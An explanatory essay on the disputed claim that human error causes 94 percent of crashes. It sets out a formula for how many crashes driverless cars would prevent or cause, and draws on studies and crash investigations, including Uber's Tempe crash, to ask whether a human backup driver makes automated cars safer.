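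Shinar's view is not settled opinion. *Crash causation, countermeasures, and policy* (2024), an editorial by Shinar and Ezra Hauer for a collection of papers on the subject, reports that researchers often reach different conclusions and asks whether in-depth studies of crash causes are helpful at all.

### How the figure spread

A year before NHTSA published its fact sheet, the robotics site Robohub (2014) wrote that human error causes some 90 percent of crashes "at least in part", a qualification that later users of the figure dropped. Robohub considered the figure a good place to start discussing automation but a bad place to end.

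In its monthly report for May 2015, Google (2015) applied the 94 percent figure to the thousands of minor accidents that happen on American streets every day, more than half of which may go unreported. The survey could not have included unreported accidents, because it only counted crashes where police were at the scene. Two months later, Urmson told students in the interview he gave to Google's blog that human error caused 94 percent of the more than one million traffic deaths worldwide each year, although the survey covered only American crashes.

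Mark Rosekind, the head of NHTSA, applied the figure to fatal crashes in January 2016, according to FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016). Transportation secretary Elaine Chao did the same in her message introducing the U.S. Department of Transportation's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, where she called human error the major factor in 94 percent of fatal crashes and said automation could address their "root cause". Yet fewer than 1 percent of the drivers in the survey had died, and nearly half were unhurt. The true share for fatal crashes could be higher or lower than 94 percent.

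Waymo (2017) was more careful in its safety report that October, writing that 94 percent of crashes "involve" human error, which leaves room for other causes. In December 2018, NHTSA's public web page *Automated Vehicles for Safety* was less careful, basing the case for automated vehicles on the "critical and tragic fact" that 94 percent of serious crashes were due to human error. The page, where most people would see the figure, did not include the agency's own warning. Streetsblog (2020) reported that by early 2020 the association of state transportation departments was calling human error "the cause of 94 percent of all serious crashes" in a video.

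Waymo rewrote the introduction to its safety report in 2020 and left out the sentence that gave a percentage for human error. The new introduction gives the number of road deaths worldwide and says that Waymo's technology could save thousands of lives (Waymo, 2020).

### The campaign against 94 percent

Safe-road advocates objected mainly to the number's effect on policy. A city that believes drivers cause nearly every crash has little reason to move a crossing or narrow a road. Leah Shahum, director of the Vision Zero Network, which campaigns to end road deaths, said in Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) that the "myth" kept communities from adopting policies and street designs that would save lives, especially those of children, older people, pedestrians and cyclists.

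Their most powerful ally was Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport disasters. In January 2022 she told the Associated Press that NHTSA's use of the figure was "dangerous" because it relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility, including the Transportation Department. Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that auto safety groups had written to Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg the month before, and that NHTSA promised to change the wording. NHTSA removed the figure within days, according to Streetsblog's interview with Homendy, *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

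She complained there that after NHTSA put the number on its automated vehicles page, the companies had used it to claim that their cars would "just fix it". Asked for the real percentage, she said that road users' decisions explained some crashes, "but it ain't 94 percent". She did not offer another number. Her main point was that planners, engineers, carmakers and regulators should share responsibility for preventing crashes, and a different percentage for drivers would not settle how to divide that responsibility.

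Homendy's own agency has shown the habit she criticised. Visual Expert, a site on human factors in accidents, cites a 2009 study of 27 of the board's investigations, which found that the board had attributed causation to a person in 26. Vice overstated the criticism when it called the 94 percent "made up" and said there was no good evidence that human error was the cause of most crashes. The number came from thousands of careful investigations, and people gave it a meaning that NHTSA had warned against. Despite its biases, the Indiana study is evidence that human error was at least one cause of most crashes.

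In the same month the Transportation Department adopted the safe system approach, as the NTSB (2022) had urged. This approach assumes that people will make mistakes and aims to design roads, vehicles and speed limits so that those mistakes do not kill anyone. Bel Geddes had started from the same assumption, as do the developers of driverless cars, who draw a different conclusion.

The 94 percent figure remained in use after its removal. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing a Safe Vehicle Autonomy Future* (2024) still attributed 94 percent of vehicle accidents to human error, and Tesla was still citing the figure in 2026. As of July 2026, NHTSA no longer gave a percentage on its web page on automated vehicles. It endorsed the safe system approach there but still argued that advanced automation promises safer travel by taking the driver out of the "chain of events" behind a crash. Jeff Farrah,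 speaking for the industry, made a similar argument in Congress in June 2025, when he spoke of "removing opportunities for human error".

NHTSA has also turned to narrower figures, according to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*. About half of road deaths involve people not wearing seat belts, a third involve alcohol or drugs, and 30 percent involve speeding. These also add up to more than 100 percent, since the same driver can be drunk, speeding and unbelted. They are still more useful than the 94 percent figure because they concern deaths and particular behaviours. A computer cannot drive drunk, but a missing seat belt makes a crash deadlier without causing it, and a driverless car can carry an unbelted passenger too.

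### Removing one cause is enough

Supporters of driverless cars can accept nearly all of this criticism and still defend the first premise. Removing one cause can be enough to prevent a crash, even if it isn't the most important one. In the fog crash, the branch, the missing signal and the shape of the road all contributed, and the planners may deserve most of the blame. But a car that had kept to 30 miles an hour would have stopped 40 feet short of the pedestrian, even with the branch in place and no signal at the crossing.

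This reply is strong because it separates blame from prevention. Homendy and the safe-road advocates object that citing the 94 percent figure excuses other people who share responsibility. They may be right, but an engineer can agree with them and still ask which single change would prevent the most crashes. Roads differ in thousands of ways, and a city has to fix its crossings one at a time, whereas almost every crash involves a driver, so a better driver might prevent almost any of them. Shinar's argument that the cure need not match the stated cause also supports this reply, because it means that roadworks are not the only possible remedy for a bad road, just as remedies aimed at humans are not the only ones for human error.

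In the algebra of the removal argument, *e* is the share of crashes that come from human error. The reply implies that *e* should include every crash that would not have happened without the error, whatever else contributed, because the aim is prevention. The Indiana study's 93 percent is therefore a closer estimate than its 46 to 66 percent, which covers only crashes caused by error alone. NHTSA's 94 percent is newer and nationally representative, but it is weaker evidence for *e* because the agency's researchers never judged whether the crash would have happened without the critical reason. Threshold bias matters less here than it does for questions of blame, because applying stricter standards to roads and cars would add causes to the list without removing the driver's error.

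The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. In most crashes, a driver could probably have prevented the collision by acting differently. That doesn't establish how many of those crashes a machine would prevent. The largest category in NHTSA's table covers drivers who failed to look or who looked without seeing, and software can also fail to recognise a pedestrian in the camera's view. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, estimated that driverless vehicles would probably prevent only about a third of crashes, as Claims Journal (2020) reported.

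The premise is also no reason to prefer a driverless car to other remedies. Trimming the branch would have prevented the fog crash, and so would a signal, a speed hump or automatic braking with the same man at the wheel. Because different remedies can prevent the same crash, their benefits cannot simply be added together. Driverless cars would have fewer crashes to prevent in a city that had already rebuilt its crossings.

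The percentage also doesn't measure how well people drive. If engineers fixed every fault in roads and vehicles, there would be fewer crashes, but the share assigned to drivers would rise towards 100 percent. If every car were driverless, the drivers' share would fall to zero and the vehicles' share would approach 100 percent, whether the roads had become safer or more dangerous.

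## How many crashes would a machine driver prevent?

Before driverless cars had covered many miles, people could only forecast how many human crashes a machine would avoid (the second premise) and how many new ones it would cause (the third). A short formula combines the two forecasts:

*R* = *H*(1 − *v*) + *n*

Here *H* is the crash rate of human drivers, *v* is the share of those crashes a machine would avoid, *n* is the rate of new crashes the machine would cause, and *R* is the machine's crash rate. This simplifies the algebra in the first section by merging *e* and *p* into *v* and leaving out *r*, the crashes that happen because no person was there to avert them.

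Suppose that people have 4 crashes per million miles (*H* = 4). An optimist might take NHTSA's 94 percent as the share that a machine would avoid (*v* = 0.94) and expect no new crashes (*n* = 0). The machine would then have 0.24 crashes per million miles. If *v* is 0.33 and *n* is 0.5, it has 3.18, only about a fifth fewer than people have. The values of *H* and *n* are illustrative, but 4 is realistic. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in four American urban areas, excluding freeways.

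By the same formula, a machine that avoids a third of human crashes can cause up to 1.32 new ones per million miles before it is more dangerous than a human driver. If it avoids 94 percent, the limit is 3.76.

### The Insurance Institute's estimate

The 0.33 comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, its researchers Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) reviewed more than 5,000 crashes from the NHTSA survey behind the 94 percent figure and sorted the drivers' errors into five categories. A crash could fall into more than one category.

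| Drivers' errors | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other kind of error | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Choosing the wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
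| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's speed | 17% |

The researchers then imagined that every vehicle was driverless. They assumed that the machines would perceive hazards better than people do and would never be drunk, ill or asleep. On those assumptions, the crashes in the top two rows, 33 percent of the total, would disappear. The other 67 percent could remain, including some that no driver could have avoided, such as those that began with a broken axle. The shares in the lower three rows overlap because a driver who was speeding may also have misjudged a gap.

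IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) gives the machine little credit for preventing crashes because seeing a hazard is only the first step in avoiding it. Its example is the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software at first had trouble identifying her at the side of the road. Once it had identified her, it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car, and then failed to carry out the right evasive manoeuvre.

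Even so, the rule was strict, because the researchers assumed that a crash could still happen with a machine at the wheel if the driver had been both distracted and speeding. A machine that detected the hazard two seconds earlier might have stopped in time even at the higher speed. The estimate was generous in another respect, since preventing the full 33 percent would take perfect sensors and systems that never malfunctioned. For a car that came close to that standard, a third is better read as a minimum than as a forecast.

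### Speed and risk as design choices

The researchers' main point was about crashes that involved planning and deciding, since drivers were speeding in 23 percent of all crashes and making illegal manoeuvres in 15 percent. People often do these things on purpose. A man who drives at 50 in a 40 zone may see the road well and just want to get home. A company could build a car that also trades safety for speed, perhaps because its passengers dislike slow journeys, and that car would have some of the same crashes. The value of *v* therefore depends partly on whether the designers put safety or convenience first when the two conflict, so two cars with identical sensors could have very different crash rates.

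PAVE (2020), a coalition that includes driverless car companies, objected on the day the study came out. It said that engineers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws, and that these behaviours accounted for 38 percent of crashes in the study. PAVE put the preventable share at 72 percent. It apparently added the 38 percent to the study's original total of 34 percent, which, as Axios' *Parsing Autonomous Vehicle claims* (2020) shows, included a slightly higher share for perception. If *n* stays at 0.5, this assumption about how the car behaves raises *v* from 0.33 to 0.72 and cuts the machine's forecast crash rate by about half, from 3.18 to 1.62.

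PAVE also said that no developer had hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed, according to Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Other replies were milder. Bellon (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention*, quotes Jack Weast of Mobileye, a maker of driving automation, who said that crashes would never fall to zero while people still drove. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, said that cutting deaths by even a third would be something to be proud of. Bellon also reports that PAVE called any estimate of crash avoidance "fundamentally speculative", which would include its own estimate of 72 percent.

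PAVE was right that a company can choose to build a law-abiding car, and the researchers had said much the same. Its number is less convincing, because obeying the law does not prevent every crash in which speed played a part. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a woman driving a 1993 Toyota Camry downhill round a bend in the rain, close to the 40 mph limit. Her rear tyres had no tread left, and the car slid on a quarter of an inch of standing water, crossed the opposite lane and hit a utility pole. NHTSA's researchers gave the tyres as the critical reason and listed "too fast for conditions" as an associated factor. A machine that only kept to the limit would probably have hit the pole too. To avoid the crash, it would have had to slow down for the water. IIHS argues that driverless cars will need to drive more slowly than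 people do in poor visibility or where there are many pedestrians.

Even a careful machine may be unable to prevent some crashes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues think driverless cars would probably eliminate the many crashes caused by impaired, distracted or reckless drivers. They are unsure whether driverless cars would prevent the rest, for which no driver is directly responsible.

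### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo tried to measure how many crashes its software would avoid. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Chandler is in the area where Waymo was running driverless taxis. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing why Waymo wanted the reconstructions. The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software in a simulation. They excluded roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour and did not replace motorcyclists or the drivers of heavy vehicles, which left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace.

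If the original driver had been speeding, a car that kept to the limit would reach the junction a few seconds later and miss the other vehicle by luck. The researchers therefore adjusted the starting point so that the two would still collide if neither reacted. They also assumed that the other road user would do nothing to avoid the collision. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

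In 52 of the simulations, the software replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light. It avoided all 52 crashes without braking or swerving hard, usually just by stopping at the light, staying in its lane or waiting for a gap before turning. In the other 39, it replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's move. It avoided 32 of these crashes and made 4 less severe. In the remaining 3, another vehicle hit the car from behind, as in the original crash.

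The 4 crashes that the software made less severe all involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path at the last moment. In one of them, the software cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to 13, and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11 percent to less than 1. The software avoided all 16 collisions with pedestrians, most of whom had crossed without the right of way. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) noted that the surrounding county regularly ranks among those with the highest rates of pedestrian deaths in NHTSA's statistics.

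These results support the Insurance Institute's argument about design, even though the numbers look so different. Waymo had programmed its car not to speed or run red lights, so the car avoided crashes that Mueller and colleagues expected to persist if designers built cars to drive like people.

### An attentive human for comparison

Police had reported that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, so outperforming them was an easy test. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore modeled a human driver who is never impaired and always looking at the danger, though they acknowledged that no such person exists. They based the model's reaction times on recordings of real driving, so that it responded sooner when a danger became obvious quickly. They also gave it the braking and swerving typical of people in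 near-crashes.

The analysis left out the 3 rear-end crashes, which the car could not have avoided, leaving 36 in which Waymo's software had to respond to someone else. In 20 of these, the software avoided trouble early, for instance by slowing gently, so there was no emergency to test. In the other 16, it needed to brake or swerve hard. The software avoided 12 of those 16 crashes and the human model avoided 10. The software reduced the overall risk of serious injury by 93 percent, and the model reduced it by 84 percent.

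The model took over only once an emergency had begun, at the speed Waymo's software had already set. On these figures, a person who approached as cautiously as the software and then reacted like the model would have avoided 30 of the 36 crashes, only two fewer than the software. Most of the benefit over the original drivers therefore seems to come from caution and constant attention, with only a little from faster reactions. Caution can also mean more than keeping to the speed limit. One of the original drivers was travelling just below it, and the model, which started at Waymo's slightly higher speed, had a higher risk of injury than that driver.

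The simulations have several weaknesses as a measure of *v*. Waymo was testing its own product. The researchers relied on a single reconstruction of each crash, left out most of the surrounding traffic and modelled only the sensors' average performance. All the crashes with recorded road conditions happened on dry roads. The software avoided some collisions so narrowly that slightly different timing might have changed the result. Most of the original vehicles lacked automatic emergency braking, so people driving newer cars would avoid some of the same crashes.

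The simulations cannot be used to estimate *n*, because each began with a crash that people had already had and so could not include a kind of crash that only a machine would cause. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledged this and added that machines may fail in different ways from people.

### From driving errors to coding errors

Mary "Missy" Cummings, a safety engineer, told the Senate in 2016 that self-driving systems were not ready. She later worked as a senior safety adviser at NHTSA. The first lesson in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, was that "human errors in operation get replaced by human errors in coding".

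Cummings reasons that people write the software, that all software contains errors, and that the errors multiply as the software becomes more complex. Removing the driver therefore moves human error from the end of the chain of events to the beginning. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point in 1983 about the designers of automated systems. Cummings adds that coding errors are harder to deal with because they are latent, meaning they can go unnoticed until the right conditions trigger them.

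She supports this with crashes she blames on faulty software. A Pony.ai car hit a sign in October 2021, and a TuSimple lorry hit a concrete barrier in April 2022. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn across traffic and stopped halfway. It had predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Prius hit the robotaxi, and passengers in both cars were hurt.

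In the fourth example, from March 2023, a Cruise car drove into the back of an articulated bus, a long bus with a flexible joint in the middle. The software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The car's laser sensor had measured the bus correctly, but the software rejected the measurement. A person paying attention would be very unlikely to make this mistake, so the crash belongs in *n*. It is also evidence that better sensors don't always improve perception.

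"Coding" covers several kinds of error here. In a lecture summarised in PSW Science's *The 2,486th Meeting of the Society*, Cummings traced a crash involving a lorry to an ordinary programming mistake. The program had failed to clear a memory buffer, which holds data temporarily. The bus crash came from a model that did not fit an unusual vehicle, an error that is harder to find by checking the code line by line.

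Her examples show that machines cause new crashes, but not how often. Some of her evidence comes from cars with driver assistance, which had people at the wheel. She cites 758 complaints from owners of two Tesla models about phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. The complaints reveal a weakness in the technology but do not measure how often driverless cars suffer from it. She also wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Teoh and colleagues later found that driverless Waymo cars were hit from behind 40 percent less often than human-driven cars, although no difference is just within the margin of error.

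Reports from test drives are not much more help. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examined cases from 2022 and 2023 in which a test car left automated mode. The test driver initiated 86 percent of these, sometimes only as a precaution. The study sorted the automated systems' failures into six groups: finding the car's own position, perception, prediction, planning, control, and the system as a whole. The middle four closely match the Insurance Institute's categories of human error. But the companies gave a distinct description in only 4 percent of the reports, too few to show how often each kind of failure occurs.

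Cummings also studied the crash rates of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox in California. She found a relatively high number of crashes, according to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, and linked them to phantom braking and to the cars' difficulty coping with how people drive. Whether a robotaxi crashes less often than a human depends on which drivers it is compared with. In her figures, drivers in general had about 2.2 non-fatal crashes per million miles on roads other than interstates, while drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft had nearly 14. A robotaxi with 3.18 crashes per million miles would be worse than the average driver and far better than the average Uber driver.

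The best available check on *n* comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute. They read the reports of 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police, and judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in 5 of them, perhaps as many as 10. Over about 50 million miles, that is 0.1 to 0.2 crashes per million, well below the illustrative 0.5. Given Waymo's overall rate of 1.28, this implies that *v* is a little over 0.7. That is close to PAVE's 72 percent, though the two figures cover different kinds of crash.

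This check is rough. It may count crashes that a human driver might also have caused, and it may miss some in which the car braked for no reason and was hit from behind, because the car can look blameless. Waymo's figure also does not apply to other companies. Cruise's cars were the main contributor in 6, perhaps 9, of 41 driverless crashes, but the researchers had no mileage figures to calculate a rate.

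Counting crashes can also miss harm that a machine adds to a crash someone else caused. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned beneath it. A person would probably have stayed still, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). The accident led to Cruise losing its licences.

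### Faults and repairs shared by a fleet

A driver who looks down at a phone affects how only one car is driven, while a software fault is present in every car that runs the same version. Suppose that 1,000 cars a day pass through some new and confusing roadworks. If each human driver has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake, about 10 will make one on a typical day, and rarely more than 20. If there is instead a 1 percent chance that the cars' shared software cannot handle the roadworks, the expected number of mistakes is still 10, but there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 cars will make the same mistake.

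The formula gives the same result for these two situations because it uses only averages. But they are very different for a city's emergency services, and for anyone trying to judge safety from a short record. A fleet could drive for months without trouble and still have a serious fault that had not yet appeared on the road. Cummings warns that this can happen when a fleet moves to a city with different buses, since the software may have learned to recognise only the buses in the previous city.

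The clearest shared failures so far have been stoppages. Cummings describes a traffic jam involving 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection to the company's operations centre. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she recalls that Waymo's cars stopped to wait for remote staff during a power cut in San Francisco the previous December and gridlocked the city. Human drivers also struggle when traffic lights fail, but they don't all stop and wait for instructions.

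Shared software is an equally large advantage. A driver who illegally passes a stopped school bus may or may not learn from it, as Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* points out, and other drivers learn nothing. If engineers correct the same mistake in software, they can change the behaviour of thousands of cars at once. Each fault they fix lowers *n* for the whole fleet, whereas new human drivers must each learn from the beginning.

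That advantage depends on engineers finding the cause and testing the remedy. In 2023 Cummings called the cause of phantom braking "still a mystery", despite thousands of complaints. CBT News' *Waymos safer than humans* mentions a "string of recent recalls" at Waymo in 2026. The recalls are evidence that faults reached the fleet and that the company had a formal way to deal with them. An update can also introduce a new fault, which will reach every car as quickly as a repair would.

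## Why not keep a person as the backup?

A machine that makes errors of its own seems to need someone to catch them, and the obvious candidate is the person in the driver's seat. The fifth premise of the removal argument is that this would not make travel safer, so *B*, the crash total with a human backup, would be no lower than the driverless total *D*. The difference between them depends on what the backup does:

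*B* = *D* − *a* + *c*

Here *a* is the number of crashes the person averts, and *c* is the number that happen only because the person is there. The person might grab the wheel at the wrong moment, or designers might leave out a safety feature because they expect the person to step in. If *D* is 65, a backup who averts 20 crashes and adds 10 brings the total down to 55. If the backup watches films and averts only 5 crashes but still adds 10, the total rises to 70. The fifth premise holds when *a* is no larger than *c*.

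### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known reasons to expect little from a human backup come from industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described control rooms where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by for anything abnormal. She wrote that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and want to eliminate him, but that their own errors can be a major source of trouble. She had no figures on these errors, because people who had collected them found them hard to interpret and were reluctant to publish. Designers also leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, with little help in doing them.

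One of the backup operator's jobs is to take over when the automation fails. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a computer may perform like a beginner. Yet operators take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over at once doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

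The other job is to watch for failures. Experiments on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect failures, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Checking the computer's decisions is even harder. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task", because companies install the computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can.

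Drivers differ from plant operators in some ways. A commuter who drives by hand to the freeway keeps some practice, and a car drifting out of its lane is easier to notice than an odd reading on a control panel. But a driver has seconds to respond, while a plant operator may have minutes, and most drivers have no training in supervising a machine.

Bainbridge suggested a period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automation that fails obviously instead of hiding a growing problem. She did not conclude that the operator should be removed, but she thought that a process should shut itself down where this was simple and cheap, and that failures developing within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response. Such fast failures are common on the road, and a car, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop. Her criteria therefore favour automatic emergency braking, whoever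 does the rest of the driving.

### Google's commuters

Google ran into the problem of inattentive drivers in the autumn of 2012, when it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project. Waymo recounts that the volunteers drove to the freeway themselves, merged, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to watch the road at all times and knew a camera was filming them. Within weeks, the team had footage of a man turning round to search the back seat for his laptop, so he could charge his phone, while the car travelled at 65 miles an hour.

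The volunteers loved the cars. One woman found that she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. The volunteers felt this relief because they had stopped concentrating, even though Google had asked them to keep paying attention.

The trial is a vivid example but weak evidence. Google's account does not give the number of volunteers or how long they looked away, and it does not compare them with commuters driving ordinary cars, who also get distracted. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) found that drivers enrolled in safe-driving programmes had used their phones shortly before impact in 7 to 8 percent of crashes.

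Lipson and Kurman, writing in Nautilus, describe an experiment in which Virginia Tech researchers put 12 drivers on a test track in cars that could steer and keep their distance. While the car was steering, 58 percent of the drivers watched a DVD and a quarter read. Over about three hours, the drivers spent roughly a third of the time looking away from the road. But the researchers had made distraction tempting, and some drivers still resisted it. The researchers had encouraged the drivers to bring phones, supplied reading material and food, and seated a colleague beside them who was playing a DVD on a laptop.

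### How long a handover takes

A distracted driver can still be a useful backup if there is enough time to return to driving. Google cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and an NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over. Newer measurements vary even more. A systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), found that study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for individual non-urgent handovers. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels roughly 480 to 760 feet in five to eight seconds.

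| Measurement | Seconds | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean in the 2025 review | 2.72 | 260 feet |
| Virginia Tech study cited by Google | 5 to 8 | 480 to 760 feet |
| Slowest drivers in the NHTSA study cited by Google | 17 | 1,620 feet |
| Handovers that were not urgent | 1.9 to 25.7 | 180 to 2,450 feet |

The longest times overstate the danger, because drivers with no reason to hurry take their time. The review found that drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they are absorbed in another task. It also found that results from real cars can differ substantially from simulator results. The short average is not very reassuring either, because a carmaker has to allow for slow drivers as well as typical ones. A driver can also have both hands on the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road.

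A car travelling at 65 miles an hour must recognise trouble about 950 feet ahead to give its driver ten seconds' notice. A car that can do this could often just slow down instead. Asking the driver to take over therefore works best for things the car can foresee, such as the end of its operating domain, and worst for sudden hazards.

People using driver assistance often take over without being asked. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from such systems on real roads, and examined 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. In about two thirds of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system had switched off, so they were evidently watching.

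Taking over did not remove the danger at once. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking) fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, it was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, on average. Brakes take time to act, so the gap might shrink in much the same way for someone who had been driving by hand all along. The recordings also leave out drivers who should have taken over and never did, the group that matters most to the fifth premise.

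### The death in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had an employee on board as a human backup. The operator had completed a three-week training course and had travelled the test route 73 times with the software driving. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she was streaming a television show on her phone when Herzberg began to wheel a bicycle across the dry, lit street ahead, at night and away from any crosswalk.

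| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds back the brakes for a second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holds back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Has not yet taken control |
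| 0.02 | Is about to hit Herzberg at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, although Uber's operators sometimes encountered them. The designers added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking at false alarms and to give the operator time to take control. If a crash was unavoidable by the end of the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

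The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and still prevent the crash. The operator had looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the three minutes before the crash.

Uber had taken away other protections. It had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and although a camera filmed the operators, supervisors rarely watched the recordings. While its own software was driving, Uber switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With ideal sensors, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

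The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Marc Green, a human-factors consultant, thinks this order is wrong. He argues in *Death By Uber 4* that so many routine laps made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and he finds it inexplicable that the investigators then blamed the operator for it. Shinar similarly objects to crash studies that judge drivers by the standard of someone who is always alert. But the operator put her phone in place before setting off and streamed video for the whole trip. That was her choice, and Uber should have expected some operators to make it.

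The crash is good evidence that *a* can be small and that *c* is real, since Uber delayed automatic braking partly because it had someone on board who could brake. But the crash doesn't show that the car would have been safer empty, because with the same software it would still have hit Herzberg.

### What driver assistance does to attention and crashes

Owners of cars with driver assistance have no employer to supervise them, so manufacturers rely on reminders. Malay Mail (2024) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study in which 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. In a month-long study of Volvo's system, drivers were much more likely to check a phone or eat while using it than when driving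 unassisted, and some did so while obeying the system's rules. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that if people learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will do exactly that.

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads as long as they keep watching the road, and a camera checks their eyes. In early 2024, two Fords using it hit stationary cars at more than 70 miles an hour, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that neither the drivers nor the cars had braked or steered. The driver in San Antonio had repeatedly looked at the car's display, and brief glances at the road were enough to reset the warning timer. In Philadelphia,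 the camera could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of it.

Moments before each crash, the driver of the car ahead had swerved round the stationary vehicles, so attentive drivers could respond. The Philadelphia driver, though, was impaired and speeding, and might have crashed in any car. Ford pointed out to CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This finding supports the critics of human backups more than it helps Ford, because it means people died while the equipment was working as designed.

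Some evidence suggests, however, that experienced users of driver assistance can stay attentive. InsideEVs describes an older Insurance Institute experiment in which an SUV with a teddy bear on its back repeatedly passed the test car. Almost all the drivers who had used driver assistance before noticed the bear and could say how often it had passed, while drivers new to the technology did less well. Practice may help some people notice more of the road, though others learn from it how little attention they need to pay.

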